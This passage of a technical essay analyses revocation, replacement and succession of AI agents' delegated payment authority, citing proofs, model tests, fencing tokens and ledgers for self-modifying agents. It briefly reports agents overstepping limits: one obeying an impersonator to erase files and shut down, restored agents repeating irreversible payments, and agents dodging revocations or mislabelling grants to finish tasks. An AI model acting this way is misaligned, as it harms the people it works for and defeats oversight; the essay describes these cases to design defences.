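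They then withdrew 1,960 grants one at a time and compared several revocation methods with the formula. The cascade down the tree gave the exact result for only 35.7% of the withdrawals. In 320 selected withdrawals where a shared agent still had another grantor, the formula always preserved the agent and the tree cascade never did. A cascade confined to one organisation was exact for 49.0% of the withdrawals, but missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

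The formula was certain to score perfectly, because Liu and colleagues used it to define the right answer. The replay does provide evidence that the other methods give wrong answers on graphs produced by working agent software, and that a gateway can check the right answer from a proof made up of signed records, without consulting a central server. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains one chain of signed, unrevoked grants. For each agent that loses authority, it contains a complete list of the grants that agent had accepted, signed by the agent's own operator. Without that list, a dishonest issuer could leave out G4 and make C appear to have lost its authority. The checker accepted all 500 genuine proofs and rejected 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and 260 proofs with a grant left out. Verification took a little under half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents,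 and a gateway would do it once when a revocation arrives, not at every payment.

The guarantee assumes that the gateway has received every revocation. If B's withdrawal has not arrived yet, the gateway will correctly compute that A's withdrawal removes nobody, and will let C pay. Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations to a separate system and do not cover operators who sign contradictory statements.

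The 500 runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because repeated runs of a workflow produce the same graph. Treating the 25 cases as the sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that the tree cascade removes too many agents for 46.9% of grants, with a 95% interval from 29.3% to 64.8%. The replay also counts a call from one agent to another as a delegation when the call names a permission. In a real company, a planner might call a shared agent without meaning to authorise it independently, and the second chain would then exist only because of how the software was built. The same doubt applies to their survey of 28 outside LangGraph applications, where 31 of 47 extracted graphs contained a point with several incoming arrows. Those arrows show the order in which a program runs its parts, and the developers may not have meant them as grants.

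### What the record must retain

Before they added revocation, Griffiths and Wade could store a user's rights to a table in at most two rows, one for rights the user could pass on and one for the rest. To support revocation, they also had to record who made each grant. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves how much a system loses if it keeps only the current permissions.

They treat two histories as equivalent only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. For a history h, write

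ρ(h) = {z : h followed by z is valid},

where z is any sequence of later acts. A system that will never make a mistake has to distinguish any two histories with different ρ. Their theorem concerns histories that agree completely on present reachability, meaning that each principal can reach exactly the same others through chains of grants. With one root and N other principals, where N is at least 2, there are at least

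2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories that agree in this way and yet require different decisions later.

For N = 3, take the firm, A, C and D, and leave B out. In every history, the firm authorises A, A authorises C, and C authorises D. There are three possible shortcuts: the firm may also authorise C directly, the firm may authorise D directly, and A may authorise D directly. Each shortcut is either present or absent, which makes 2³ = 8 histories. In all eight, the firm reaches everyone, A reaches C and D, and C reaches D. A table of who can currently reach whom is therefore the same eight times over. Later revocations reveal the differences:

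| Shortcut to detect | Grants to revoke | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Firm to C | A to C | May C act? |
| Firm to D | A to D, and C to D | May D act? |
| A to D | Firm to D, and C to D | May D act? |

Revoking a grant that doesn't exist has no effect. In each row, the answer is yes exactly when the shortcut exists, because the revocations remove every other route to authority. Any two of the eight histories differ in at least one shortcut, so their answers differ in at least one row. A record that doesn't distinguish two of the histories will eventually allow a forbidden action or refuse a permitted one.

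The same construction works for any N. A chain of N grants has N(N−1)/2 possible forward shortcuts, and the record needs a bit for each. Without revocation, one bit per agent would be enough. A chain of 100 agents has 4,950 possible shortcuts, whose bits still fit in less than a kilobyte. The practical danger is that a summary or cache will drop the shortcuts because they look redundant. A chain of signatures that D presents has a similar gap, because it proves one route to D without showing whether others exist.

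A company could shrink the record by allowing each agent only one grantor. Choi and colleagues show that storage then grows in proportion to N log N instead of N², but the agents lose their backup grantors. If the record lists only A as C's grantor, A's withdrawal stops C, even if B would still authorize it.

### Can a language model keep the record?

An agent that plans its own work might rely on its memory of who authorised it. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of histories that end in the same revocation and request. In one pair, an organisation lets a manager post in a chat channel, and the manager passes the permission to an agent. The agent then receives the permission again, from the organisation in the first history and from the manager in the second. After 27 routine messages, the organisation revokes the manager's permission, and the agent asks to post. The correct answer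 is yes in the first history and no in the second. A model scores only if it answers both correctly, so always giving the same answer scores zero, and random guessing would average 25%.

Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were given an automatic extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word). Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 solved none of 16 pairs, and Mistral Small 4 solved two. When the researchers added a trusted decision on the current request, the first three solved all 16 and Mistral Small 4 solved 15. The models solved no pairs when given a dummy lookup in the same format, with answers unrelated to the permission records.

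These results show that the models follow a correct decision when they receive one. They do not show that the models reason badly about authority. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history and none when given the extract. The two histories in each pair had identical extracts, so no reasoning could have distinguished them from the extract alone.

The more informative test gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 the job of keeping the record. Each model read the events in eight batches and rewrote its notes after each one, seeing only its previous notes and the next eight events. The notes could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and an exact record always fitted. The researchers then announced a revocation and asked whether the agent could act. Out of 96 pairs, the models solved:

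| Information available | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own notes | 57 | 61 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Exact record | 94 | 88 |

Some errors came from the notes and others from how the model used them. Where earlier revocations had cascaded, every pair of Gemma's notes failed when a rule-based program tried to replay them. For example, a grant might remain without the grant it depended on. After grants had expired, Gemma's notes passed the replay tests in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

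Keeping the record outside the model lets a gateway block unauthorised actions that result from such errors. In separate sets of 128 runs, Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorised actions when its decisions took effect directly, and eight when a gateway checked them against a trusted record. All eight took effect in the first set and none in the second. The gateway did not improve the model's judgement, and it could not recover permitted actions that the model had failed to attempt. The scenarios were synthetic, only a few models were tested, and newer models may well keep better notes. I still expect it to make sense to keep the record outside the model, because the gateway needs an exact record whatever the agent remembers.

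### Acting under the grant that survives

If one surviving grant is enough, C can carry on after A has told it to stop, and A's withdrawal seems to have achieved nothing. Griffiths and Wade raised this objection to their own system. A loses control of a permission because of something B did, and A can't predict the outcome because it has no right to inspect C's other grants.

Part of the answer is that A never had a claim on B's grant. But this justifies only the work C does for B. Suppose A had assigned C an invoice to pay before withdrawing. If C now pays it and the gateway finds that G4 is valid, the payment goes through, even though A has cancelled it and B never asked for it. This is the confused deputy problem again, because C is using B's permission to carry out A's cancelled task. To prevent this, each payment must identify the grant it uses and belong to the work that grant was for.

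Griffiths and Wade proposed labels for this purpose. If A attaches a label to G3, and C attaches the same label when it authorises D to pay A's invoice, then A's revocation also removes D's grant, even though C still has authority from B. The ledger that Choi and colleagues use in their tests goes further and ties every delegated grant to one parent grant, so the delegated grant ends when its parent does.

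Labels change the result of A's withdrawal in the running example. It removes nobody if G5 can rest on either planner's grant, but it removes D if G5 rests on G3 alone. VERA's formula still works if the graph has separate points for C acting under A and C acting under B, with D's grant attached to the point it belongs to.

In the System R design, however, C writes the label on its own grant to D, and could leave it off or choose the wrong one. An employee might do this to avoid trouble, and an agent might do it to finish the task. The gateway would be safer if it required something C can't write, such as B's signature on the invoice. If B wants A's old invoice paid, it can adopt the task and C can give D a new grant under G4. For work already in progress, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires the switch to a surviving support to happen in one indivisible step.

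Naming the grant behind each payment also helps track the budget. If C spent 60 units under G3 before A withdrew, the amount left depends on whether the planners' limits are separate. If they are, G4 still has its full 100 units. If the firm meant both planners to draw on one budget of 100, C has 40 left.

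## Replacement: later grants and successor agents

Planner A writes the shared agent C a second grant without mentioning the one C already has. Later, the firm swaps C for a newer version. People might call either event a replacement, but they raise different problems. The second grant may or may not end the first, depending on what A meant. The newer version certainly takes over from C, and the problem is keeping both versions from paying at once.

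### When a later grant overlaps an earlier one

G3 lets C pay up to 100 units of invoices until the end of the week. Suppose C has spent 30 of them when A writes G7, which lets C pay up to 60 units until Wednesday night. Leaving B's grant aside, A could have meant any of three things:

| Effect of G7 | What C may spend on Tuesday | What C may spend on Thursday, if it has paid nothing since |
|---|---|---|
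| Adds to G3 | 130 | 70 |
| Narrows G3 for a time | 60 | 70 |
| Replaces G3 | 60 | 0 |

The amounts and dates in G7 fit every row, so a gateway cannot determine which row A meant. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with paper documents and settled it in opposite ways for powers of attorney and shareholder proxies.

A power of attorney authorises one person to act for another. Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, a new power leaves earlier ones in force, even if they are inconsistent with it, unless it expressly revokes them. The drafters had in mind an owner who has put one agent in charge of all their property and later authorises another to sign the closing papers for a house in a distant town. The owner probably does not mean to dismiss the first agent. The Florida Statutes' *Revocation of power of attorney* (2012) sets the same default.

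New York tried the reverse from September 2009, when a new power of attorney revoked every earlier one unless the signer provided otherwise. A form that let an accountant handle a tax audit therefore also cancelled any power the signer had given for other purposes. An amending bill, *NY S05589*, replaced that rule with the opposite default, and the state made the change in 2010.

A proxy authorises someone to vote a shareholder's shares, and a later proxy normally replaces an earlier one. Under the California Corporations Code's *Section 705* (2011), a proxy lasts until the shareholder revokes it, and presenting a later proxy to the meeting counts as revocation. The Delaware Code's *Title 8. Corporations* makes an exception for a proxy that is marked irrevocable, as long as it is "coupled with an interest", meaning that the holder has a stake of their own. In California, a lender who took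 the vote in return for credit can have such a stake until the borrower repays. C has no stake in the firm's account, so it has no similar claim to keep G3.

Each default suits its document, because two agents can look after different houses but a shareholder cannot cast the same vote for both sides. C's budget falls between these cases, since several grants can draw on it but nobody can spend a unit twice. Treating G7 as a replacement would be the most cautious choice, as the low figures in the last row of the table show, but it would repeat New York's mistake whenever A meant only to add a small job.

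A service that issues grants can refuse to record G7 until A marks it "add", "narrow" or "replace G3", whereas a court must interpret a document signed long ago. A's choice should affect only A's own grants, so B's grant to C stays as it was. Likewise, under the California rule, a later proxy displaces an earlier one only if the same person executed both.

A replacement rule also has to determine which grant is later. In *Concord Financial v. Tri-State Motor Tr*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, Holland (1989) reviewed a board election in which management and a rival committee had each sent shareholders a proxy card to sign. Each card revoked all earlier ones. A family trust with 800 shares signed both and dated both July 10, but the committee's card had a postmark one day later. The election inspector ignored the postmarks and counted neither card. Holland treated the envelope as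 part of the proxy and gave the votes to the committee. The closest seat had a margin of 420 votes, so the order of the trust's two cards could have decided it.

Three other shareholders had signed and mailed both cards on the same day. Nothing on the cards or envelopes showed which was later, and Holland agreed with the inspector that they were a "standoff" and counted only towards the minimum attendance. Under Delaware law the inspector could consult the cards and the company's regular records, but could not ask shareholders afterwards what they had meant. Elections need a quick and certain result, and a payment gateway needs one even more. Its designers can prevent most ties by having the issuing service number A's grants as it records them, but ties can still occur if two copies of A sign grants offline.

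### Whether the old grant comes back

If G7 only added to G3 or narrowed it, G7 did not end G3. If G7 replaced G3 and A later revokes G7 or lets it expire, C might claim that G3 is back in force.

It is safer to treat G3 as ended for good. A's decision to cancel G7 isn't a decision to reinstate G3, and if G3 revived, revoking G7 would raise C's limit from 60 units to 70. Cramer and Casini's tests similarly rule out revocations that give somebody new access. If A expects to want G3 again, A can suspend it while G7 runs and later lift the suspension without a new grant. Using a grant to narrow G3 causes a similar problem, because C's limit goes up when that grant lapses on Wednesday night. If A narrowed G3 because of doubts about C, the restriction should last until someone lifts it.

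But if G7 was never valid, for example because somebody forged it or because A had lost the right to grant, it does not replace G3, and G3 stands. Another episode in the Tri-State election ended this way. A foundation had signed management's card for its 3,050 shares, then changed its mind. The founder couldn't find the committee's card, so he took a spare management card, crossed out management's candidates, wrote in the committee's, and mailed it to the committee. But the printed text still appointed management's representatives to cast the votes, and those representatives did not see the card until the polls had closed. Holland upheld the count for management under the earlier card, although the founder testified that the foundation had switched sides.

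A failed replacement can still revoke the earlier grant. In Florida, a principal can revoke a power of attorney in a new power "or other writing signed by the principal", so a signed document that fails as a new power might still end the old one. For AI agents, the issuing service can handle revocation and replacement separately. A would ask it to end G3 and issue G7, and would specify whether G3 should end even if G7 is void. If the service restores G3 because it discovers that G7 is void only after C has made payments under it, it should count those payments against G3's limit. Otherwise, C could spend more than A ever validly allowed.

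### Two live agents or none

The firm wants to replace C with a new version, C2. It could authorise C2 first and then revoke C. Between the two steps, both agents can pay invoices, and the same invoice may be in both queues. Or it could revoke C first, but then nobody can pay invoices until C2 has its grant. The interval is normally short, but if the management program crashes between the steps, it lasts until somebody notices.

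The Uniform Power of Attorney Act allows the gap. By default, a successor agent has the original agent's authority but may not use it until every predecessor has died, resigned or otherwise stopped serving. A database can avoid both the gap and the overlap by retiring C and activating C2 in one atomic change, so that both steps take effect together or not at all. Software can keep the change atomic even through a restart. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that, in its model of agent runs, no restart exposes half of an update, such as an authorisation record without the queued request that goes with it.

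The atomic step changes only the record. C may still be running, or may have sent a payment request that has not yet reached the gateway, so the gateway needs a fence that refuses requests from the retired version.

A fence is usually a number that increases with each grant. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains this for programs that take turns writing to a shared file. A program must hold a lock to write, and the lock has a time limit so that a crashed program cannot keep it forever. Suppose one program obtains the lock with number 33, then freezes for a minute while its memory manager frees unused memory. The lock expires, and a second program obtains it with number 34 and writes to the file. The first program then resumes without detecting the delay and sends its own write with number 33. The storage server has already processed number 34, so it rejects any write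 with a lower number.

The resource has to check the number, because even if the first program checks its lock just before writing, the freeze can fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request after it leaves the program, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. A runnable version of his example comes with etcd, a database for coordinating servers, and its *contrib/lock/README.md* warns that locks with time limits cannot by themselves prevent two programs from using a resource at the same time.

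Payments need a slightly stricter rule than files. In Kleppmann's example, number 34 reaches the server only with the second program's first write. If the delayed write with number 33 had arrived before that, the server would have accepted it. This is harmless for a file if the only aim is to keep the writes in order. But a gateway using this rule would still accept a payment from C after the firm had retired it, as long as C2 had not yet sent anything. The handover itself must therefore raise the lowest number the gateway accepts.

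The numbers must also never repeat or go backwards. A counter on a single server can be lost with that server, and several servers need a consensus protocol to agree on the next number. Kleppmann made this point against Redlock, a locking method that produces no such numbers. He later accepted parts of a rebuttal by Redlock's creator but kept his conclusion. The firm's counter should cover only C's role, because a single number for the whole account would lock out both planners whenever C changed. A shared number is suitable for shutting down everything under the root.

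### One budget and several successors

A fencing number keeps an old version out but does not limit how much authority its successors receive. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study agents that can edit their own code, change the model they use and create several candidate successors. They call each version a generation. In their main example, a generation may make payments of up to 100 units in total and occupies one slot for running agents. This generation produces two candidates with harmless changes. If the system checks each candidate separately, each fits within the old generation's authority and receives a copy of its grant, so together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

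Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents that checks the whole family together. For money, the condition is

c + Σ b_g ≤ B.

Here B is the limit of the original grant, c is the total all generations have spent under it, and b_g is the unspent allowance of live generation g. Copying the grant gives 0 + 100 + 100 = 200, which exceeds the limit of 100, so the ledger rejects the copy. It would accept two allowances of 50.

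Suppose C has a limit of 100 units, has spent 30, and forks into C1 and C2. The ledger could give C1 40 units and C2 30, since 30 + 40 + 30 = 100. If C1 then spends 10, the amount spent, c, rises to 40 and C1's allowance falls to 30, so the total stays at 100. The total drops only if a generation retires with some of its allowance unspent. Zhu and Wang's rules let a successor draw only on its own predecessor's remainder, so C2 could not use C1's unspent allowance.

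Permissions such as "may pay invoices" cannot be added up like budgets. If C1 and C2 both have this permission, the union of their permissions is the same as if only one had it, so a check on the union would miss the second copy. Zhu and Wang therefore also count how many agents hold each permission. An agent whose share allows only one holder cannot pass the permission to two successors. Their prototype is stricter and never lets two live generations hold the same permission, so C1 might pay domestic suppliers while C2 pays foreign ones.

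Besides copying budgets, a fork could let two successors leak confidential data together, if one keeps the permission to read it and the other keeps the permission to send messages outside the firm. To prevent this, the ledger stores each permission as a complete description of an action, including its purpose, its destination and the origin of the data, and one generation's authority must cover the whole action. This works only if the gateway can trace the data in a message to its origin.

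A second limit, the population limit, caps the total that live agents of all generations can hold at any one time. It matters when the firm issues an entirely new grant, because c starts again from zero but the population limit still applies.

### The steps of a handover

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, C's replacement, C2, starts in quarantine. It can run and take tests, but it has no authority, and the gateway refuses any payment it attempts. The ledger lists C2 as proposed.

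Next, someone independent must approve C2. The approval names C2's identifier and a digest of its configuration, so nobody can reuse it for an altered version. A registry records who ultimately controls each approver and each proposer, and the ledger rejects an approval if the same party controls both. Three testing agents with different names would not count as independent if C's operator controlled them all. Zhu and Wang prove that a candidate cannot activate itself with records that it produced or controls. The proof does not establish that the approver assessed the candidate well. In the prototype, the approval contains only a digest of the evidence and the word "APPROVE", and nothing evaluates the evidence.

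The ledger then reserves C's unspent budget for C2. If C has spent 30 units, the reservation is for at most 70, and it is tied to the current state of the ledger. The prototype refuses new payments from C while the reservation lasts, because C could otherwise spend another 20 units between the calculation and the handover.

Finally, the ledger commits the handover in one transaction, which repeats the checks, marks C as fenced and C2 as active, and uses up the reservation. A crash therefore leaves either the old state or the new one. The gateway handles every payment in the same sequence as the handovers, so each new request falls under C's authority before the handover and under C2's after it.

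This design removes the overlap but only part of the gap. During the reservation, C is still the active version but cannot make new payments, and C2 cannot pay either. The pause should be brief if the commit follows immediately. But the prototype has no timer to release an abandoned reservation, so a crash between reserving and committing could stop payments until someone intervenes. Zhu and Wang prove safety, which a system that refuses everything would also satisfy. They state separately that a successor will eventually become active only if messages get through and storage stays available.

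A fork skips the reservation. The ledger checks all the successors together, then fences C and activates the successors in one transaction. C can't remain in service with a smaller budget. This distinguishes a fork from delegation, where C keeps working after it authorises D.

### What the successor takes over

C's spending stays on the account after C is replaced. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, an agent with a limit of 100 tokens used 90 before its replacement. The successor could use the remaining 10, and the ledger rejected any spending beyond that. Without this rule, an agent could refill its budget by releasing a new version of itself.

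C's identifier is retired with it. Zhu and Wang compute the identifier from a fresh sequence number, the original grant, the predecessor, the chain of ancestors and a digest of the configuration, so two identical copies of a program have different identifiers. A digest of the code alone would give the same identifier each time the firm installed the same code or returned to it after a revocation. The prototype's configuration digest covers eight items, including the code, the choice of model and the memory policy. A firm that wants a change of prompt to count as a new version may have to add a field for it.

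C's grants to other agents are harder to handle, because Zhu and Wang's ledger tracks the versions of an agent and leaves delegation to other systems. Suppose C has spent 30 units and D has not yet used G5, which allows it one transfer of 40. If C2 receives C's 70 unspent units and G5 stays valid, the total is 30 + 70 + 40 = 140, and the budget grows as it does in a bad fork. The firm can end G5 and give C2 all 70 units, or keep G5 and give C2 only 30. If nobody knows whether D has sent the transfer, the 40 units should stay reserved until the bank confirms what happened.

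The choice between those options should depend on why the firm is replacing C. Zhu and Wang distinguish fencing a generation, which leaves its existing descendants valid, from cutting it, which invalidates them all, including any that are offline at the time and make a request later. The firm could apply the same distinction to D. In a routine upgrade, G5 can continue, with C2 recorded as its grantor so that an agent still in service can revoke it. If the firm replaces C because it has misbehaved, G5 should end. In both cases, the handover record would have to list every grant that continues, and the gateway would treat the rest as ended.

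The protocol does not fit C's two planners well, because each generation has exactly one parent and the model cannot merge authority from several. The firm could give C2 a single allowance in the ledger, but the ledger would not record that part of it came through A, so A could not later withdraw that part alone. The firm could instead run two lines of succession, one for C acting under A and one for C acting under B, and upgrade both whenever the program changes.

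### Why old code must not bring back old authority

Suppose C2 has spent 50 of its 70 units when the firm finds a fault and wants the old version back. The simplest way is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of C's state from before the upgrade. In the saved state, C has 70 units left. If the gateway accepted that balance, total spending could reach 30 + 50 + 70 = 150.

*ACRFence* (2026) produced failures of this kind in running agents by placing a checkpoint just before an irreversible action and restoring the agent after it had acted. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, explains that ordinary protection against duplicates can miss the repeated action because a restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the receiving service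 treats it as new.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In an attack described in *ACRFence*, an employee gets approval for one action, lets the agent carry it out, and rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The restored memory still contains the single-use permission, which the employee then uses on another target. The defence is to keep the list of used permissions outside the restored state.

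These weaknesses occur in more than one product. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found recurring failures, such as outdated information about external systems and missing records of what the agent had already done there. A correctly restored checkpoint could combine conditions that had never existed at the same time. Rollback is risky but has had little study. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

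Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the firm restores C's code by creating a new generation, C3, with C2 as its predecessor. C3 needs fresh approval and gets a new identifier, and it can receive at most the 20 units that C2 left. C's old approvals do not work for C3 because they name C's identifier. The ledger must never be rolled back to an earlier state, or it would lose its record of the 50 units too.

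If the firm has cut C or another ancestor, C3 cannot take over in this way, because its chain of ancestors would contain the cut. The firm can still use the code, but only under a new root grant from an issuer outside the proposer's control. No other generation in the population may be active when that happens, and old cuts stay on record.

These rules limit what C3 may spend, but they don't prevent it from paying an invoice that C2 has already paid. Zhu and Wang's gateway detects a repeated request by its identifier. It returns the old receipt for an exact repeat and rejects a different request under the same identifier. If C3 requests the payment under a new identifier and the amount fits within its 20 units, the gateway will accept it. The firm can prevent the second payment by deriving the identifier from the invoice number, so that C2 and C3 have to use the same one.

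### How far the evaluation goes

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases that they had written in advance, with the correct decision for each. Twenty-four of the cases apply four kinds of change to each of six parts of an agent, such as its code or its model: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, an expansion of authority, and a change that weakens the controls. The other eight include a normal replacement, a fork that copies a budget, a rollback that reuses old authority, and a candidate that approves itself. The ledger should allow 14 of the 32 cases and refuse 18.

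The prototype decided all 32 correctly, both when programs called it directly and when they sent it messages. Zhu and Wang also wrote simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep authority while the session lasts | 14 | Allows every forbidden case |
| Treat any change as a new agent without authority | 18 | Refuses every permitted case |
| Check each successor against its predecessor's limits | 29 | Allows a copied budget and two cases of invalid inherited authority |
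| Revoke along chains of delegation | 23 | Allows nine forbidden cases, including rollback and overlapping versions |
| Succession protocol | 32 | None |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. Checking successors one at a time scores 29 even though it lets two successors spend 200 units, because only a few cases involve more than one generation. Its score would be lower on a set with more forks. Zhu and Wang also tested simplified rules that represent general approaches, not the products or research systems that use those approaches.

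Zhu and Wang also tested the handover for errors. They stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover to disk. It recovered to the old state 12 times and to the new state four times, and never left two active versions or none. They also had two candidates compete to succeed the same agent, with the commands arranged in 32 different orders. Only one candidate won each time, and the ledger then refused the predecessor. The commands ran one after another on a single ledger, so these tests don't show what would happen if several servers lost contact with each other. A separate checking program accepted all 64 genuine records of the 32 cases and rejected 28 that Zhu and Wang had altered and resealed with new digests.

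They also connected the ledger to two public systems for agents that change over time. In OurArk, they created a descendant agent with the system's own tools, restarted it and transferred authority to it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, they used the editing tool to make one change they had written, without running the full self-improvement process. The gateway refused the old version in both systems. This shows that the ledger can work with existing software, but a test of one descendant and one scripted edit gives little evidence about how it would handle an agent that produces hundreds of candidates on its own.

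The formal proofs cover any number of generations, under ten assumptions. One is that the system can verify who is calling it, which the prototype does not do. The hardest to meet is that every route to a protected action passes through the gateway. NIST's warning about forgotten credentials applies here. If C still has a bank password from an earlier setup, it can keep paying suppliers after the ledger has fenced it, and the ledger won't record the payments.

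## Ambiguous revocations

A firm's revocation service receives the message "Stop the payments agent" from planner A. The message identifies the shared agent C but doesn't specify what to revoke. C works under two grants, one from each planner, and has authorised D to send a transfer. The message could mean ending one grant, all of C's authority, or only C's current payment.

A revocation is ambiguous when one message admits two or more readings with different results. Let r₁ and r₂ be two readings of a message, and let P(r) be the actions the gateway would permit, now and later, after carrying out reading r. The message is ambiguous if

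P(r₁) ≠ P(r₂).

Loose wording is harmless when every reading has the same result. If B had never authorised C, and C had never delegated, "end G3" and "stop C" would permit the same actions now. They could differ later if B gives C a grant, so P has to cover later actions too. Two clear orders that contradict each other are a separate problem, because each has only one reading.

### What "stop the payments agent" leaves open

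A's message could refer to at least five objects:

| Reading | C afterwards | D afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one task | Pays all other invoices | Keeps its transfer unless it belongs to that task |
| End A's grant, G3 | Pays invoices for B | Keeps its transfer if G5 can rest on B's grant |
| Cancel C's current credential | Pays again once it has a new one | Keeps its transfer |
| End all of C's authority | Pays nothing | Keeps its transfer under a replacement grant |
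| End C's authority and everything below it | Pays nothing | Loses its transfer |

People easily confuse a grant with a credential, because the credential stands for the grant. Lodderstedt specifies that an OAuth revocation request names a token, but in Keycard, an access-control product, an operator can revoke the grant itself. Revoking the grant stops new credentials from being issued but leaves existing ones valid, so C could keep paying for a while. VERA's revocation requests name single grants, though Liu and colleagues accept that a stolen key calls for revoking everything the agent holds.

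An instruction to stop "the agent" also doesn't specify what should happen to its unfinished work or the account it used. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines harnesses, the programs that run a model and its tools, lists running tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents among the things that need handling when an agent is stopped. A harness can kill a running command and lose the partial work, or let the command continue in the background and tell the model that it is still running. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it worked in.

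If the firm has just replaced C with C2, it matters which version A meant to revoke. Suppose A writes the message at 9:59, the handover happens at 10:00, and the service reads the message a minute later, when "the payments agent" refers to C2. If A saw a fault in the program that C2 also runs, stopping C2 is right. If A was objecting to something only C had done, C has already been retired, and stopping C2 leaves the firm without an agent to pay invoices.

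A revocation's starting time can change the result as much as its target does. Rissanen and Seitz (2008), in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, describe an earlier framework, from *Revocation in the privilege calculus*, where the revoker chooses this time and so determines whether the revocation cascades. If the system checks each of C's grants against the rights C had when making it, a revocation of C's rights dated today leaves all the grants in place, while one dated last Tuesday cancels only those C made after that. None of the eight classic schemes can cancel grants selectively in this way.

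Finally, "stop" may mean suspend or end permanently. A service that suspends C can still end the grant later. But in UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), a system of signed permission tokens, nobody can undo a revocation, and the only way to repair a mistaken one is to issue a new, distinct grant.

### Who may revoke

The service must establish who sent the message before it can decide whether the sender had the right to revoke. Agents sometimes skip this step. In a case from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a stranger took the owner's display name and told an agent to erase its files, hand over administrative control and shut down. The agent obeyed. Checking a signature would have exposed the stranger, but a signature does not establish whether one party may revoke a grant that another made.

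The original grantor has the simplest claim to revoke a delegation. In *Managing Delegation in Access Control Models*, Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues (2010) call revocation "grant-dependent" if only the grantor may revoke, and "grant-independent" if anyone in the grantor's role may. In their example, a professor lets a secretary update students' notes. Only that professor can withdraw the permission under a grant-dependent rule, but any professor can under a grant-independent one. But the grantor may be slow, absent or compromised. *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* (2020) concedes that under a grantor-only rule, a delegate could misbehave for a long time before anybody removed it.

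Principals higher in the chain have a claim because the authority came through them. An issuer in a UCAN chain may revoke a delegation it did not issue, so A could cancel D's grant and leave C's alone. The root has the strongest claim, since Cramer and colleagues define it as having full power over the resource. But the firm's owner may know nothing about C, and a root key used every day is easier to steal.

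An emergency officer is outside the delegation chain. *w3 ucan*, a specification for a storage service built on UCAN, reports that allowing only issuers in the chain to revoke caused trouble in practice, because organisations wanted auditors who could revoke misbehaving members' permissions without having granted them. Cramer and Casini's strong revocation would serve the same purpose.

In Rissanen and Seitz's model, a current administrator may revoke any policy that he or she could now issue, whoever wrote it. A former administrator may not revoke any policy, even one he or she issued. Grantor-only revocation gets both cases wrong, because former administrators keep the power to revoke their policies, while their successors lack it.

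In their model, a revocation can cancel only part of a grant if the grant covers resources that belong to different authorities. In their example, Eve gives the engineering department access to a printer and a web page in a single policy. Carol, who administers printers, revokes it. When Bob, an engineer, tries to use either resource, the gateway traces Eve's policy back towards a trusted one, checking at each step whether Carol could have issued a policy for this request. She could have issued one for the printer, so the chain breaks and Bob can't print, but she couldn't have issued one for the web page, so he can still read it. Whether Eve's policy is revoked therefore depends on the request, which Rissanen and Seitz worry administrators would find hard to follow. The search for a trusted policy also becomes NP-complete if people may revoke policies that they support only indirectly.

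It seems sensible for the firm to make suspending authority easier than ending it. A could end G3 and whatever depends only on it, and the firm could end anything. The security officer could suspend any agent immediately, but would need the grantor or the firm to make the suspension permanent. California adopted a similar division for oil refineries after a 2012 fire. Perez explains that any employee may recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

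### Four responses to an unclear message

A service that reads a revocation as narrowly as possible stops one task and does the least damage if it is wrong about the rest. But the same activity can return under another name. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US court blocked a moratorium on deepwater drilling, and the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. The judge found the government in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the order covered only the first moratorium. An agent whose planner automatically reissues grants could escape a narrow revocation in the same way.

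The widest reading ends everything below C, including work nobody objected to. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two AI models. The order was clear about whom it covered, but the company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned only on July 1.

Rejecting the message avoids guessing and tells A at once that something is wrong. It may also look cautious, since Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* says a system that cannot verify an action's authority must decline to proceed. That rule prevents harm when the action is a payment, but applying it to a revocation lets the payments continue.

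The remaining response is to suspend everything that any plausible reading of the revocation would stop, and ask A which reading is correct. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* observes that a human delegate who senses ambiguity pauses and asks, while an agent with no way to escalate carries on.

This example uses invented numbers to show when the pause is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A wanted to stop all of C's work and a 70% chance that A wanted to stop only one task. A's meaning becomes clear an hour later, whatever the service does. In one version of the example, C only files documents, which somebody can move back, and in the other it makes payments that nobody can recall.

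| Invented cost | Filing | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| C keeps working, but A wanted everything stopped | 6 | 200 |
| One task continues, but A wanted it stopped | 2 | 40 |
| All work ends, but A wanted one task stopped | 20 | 20 |
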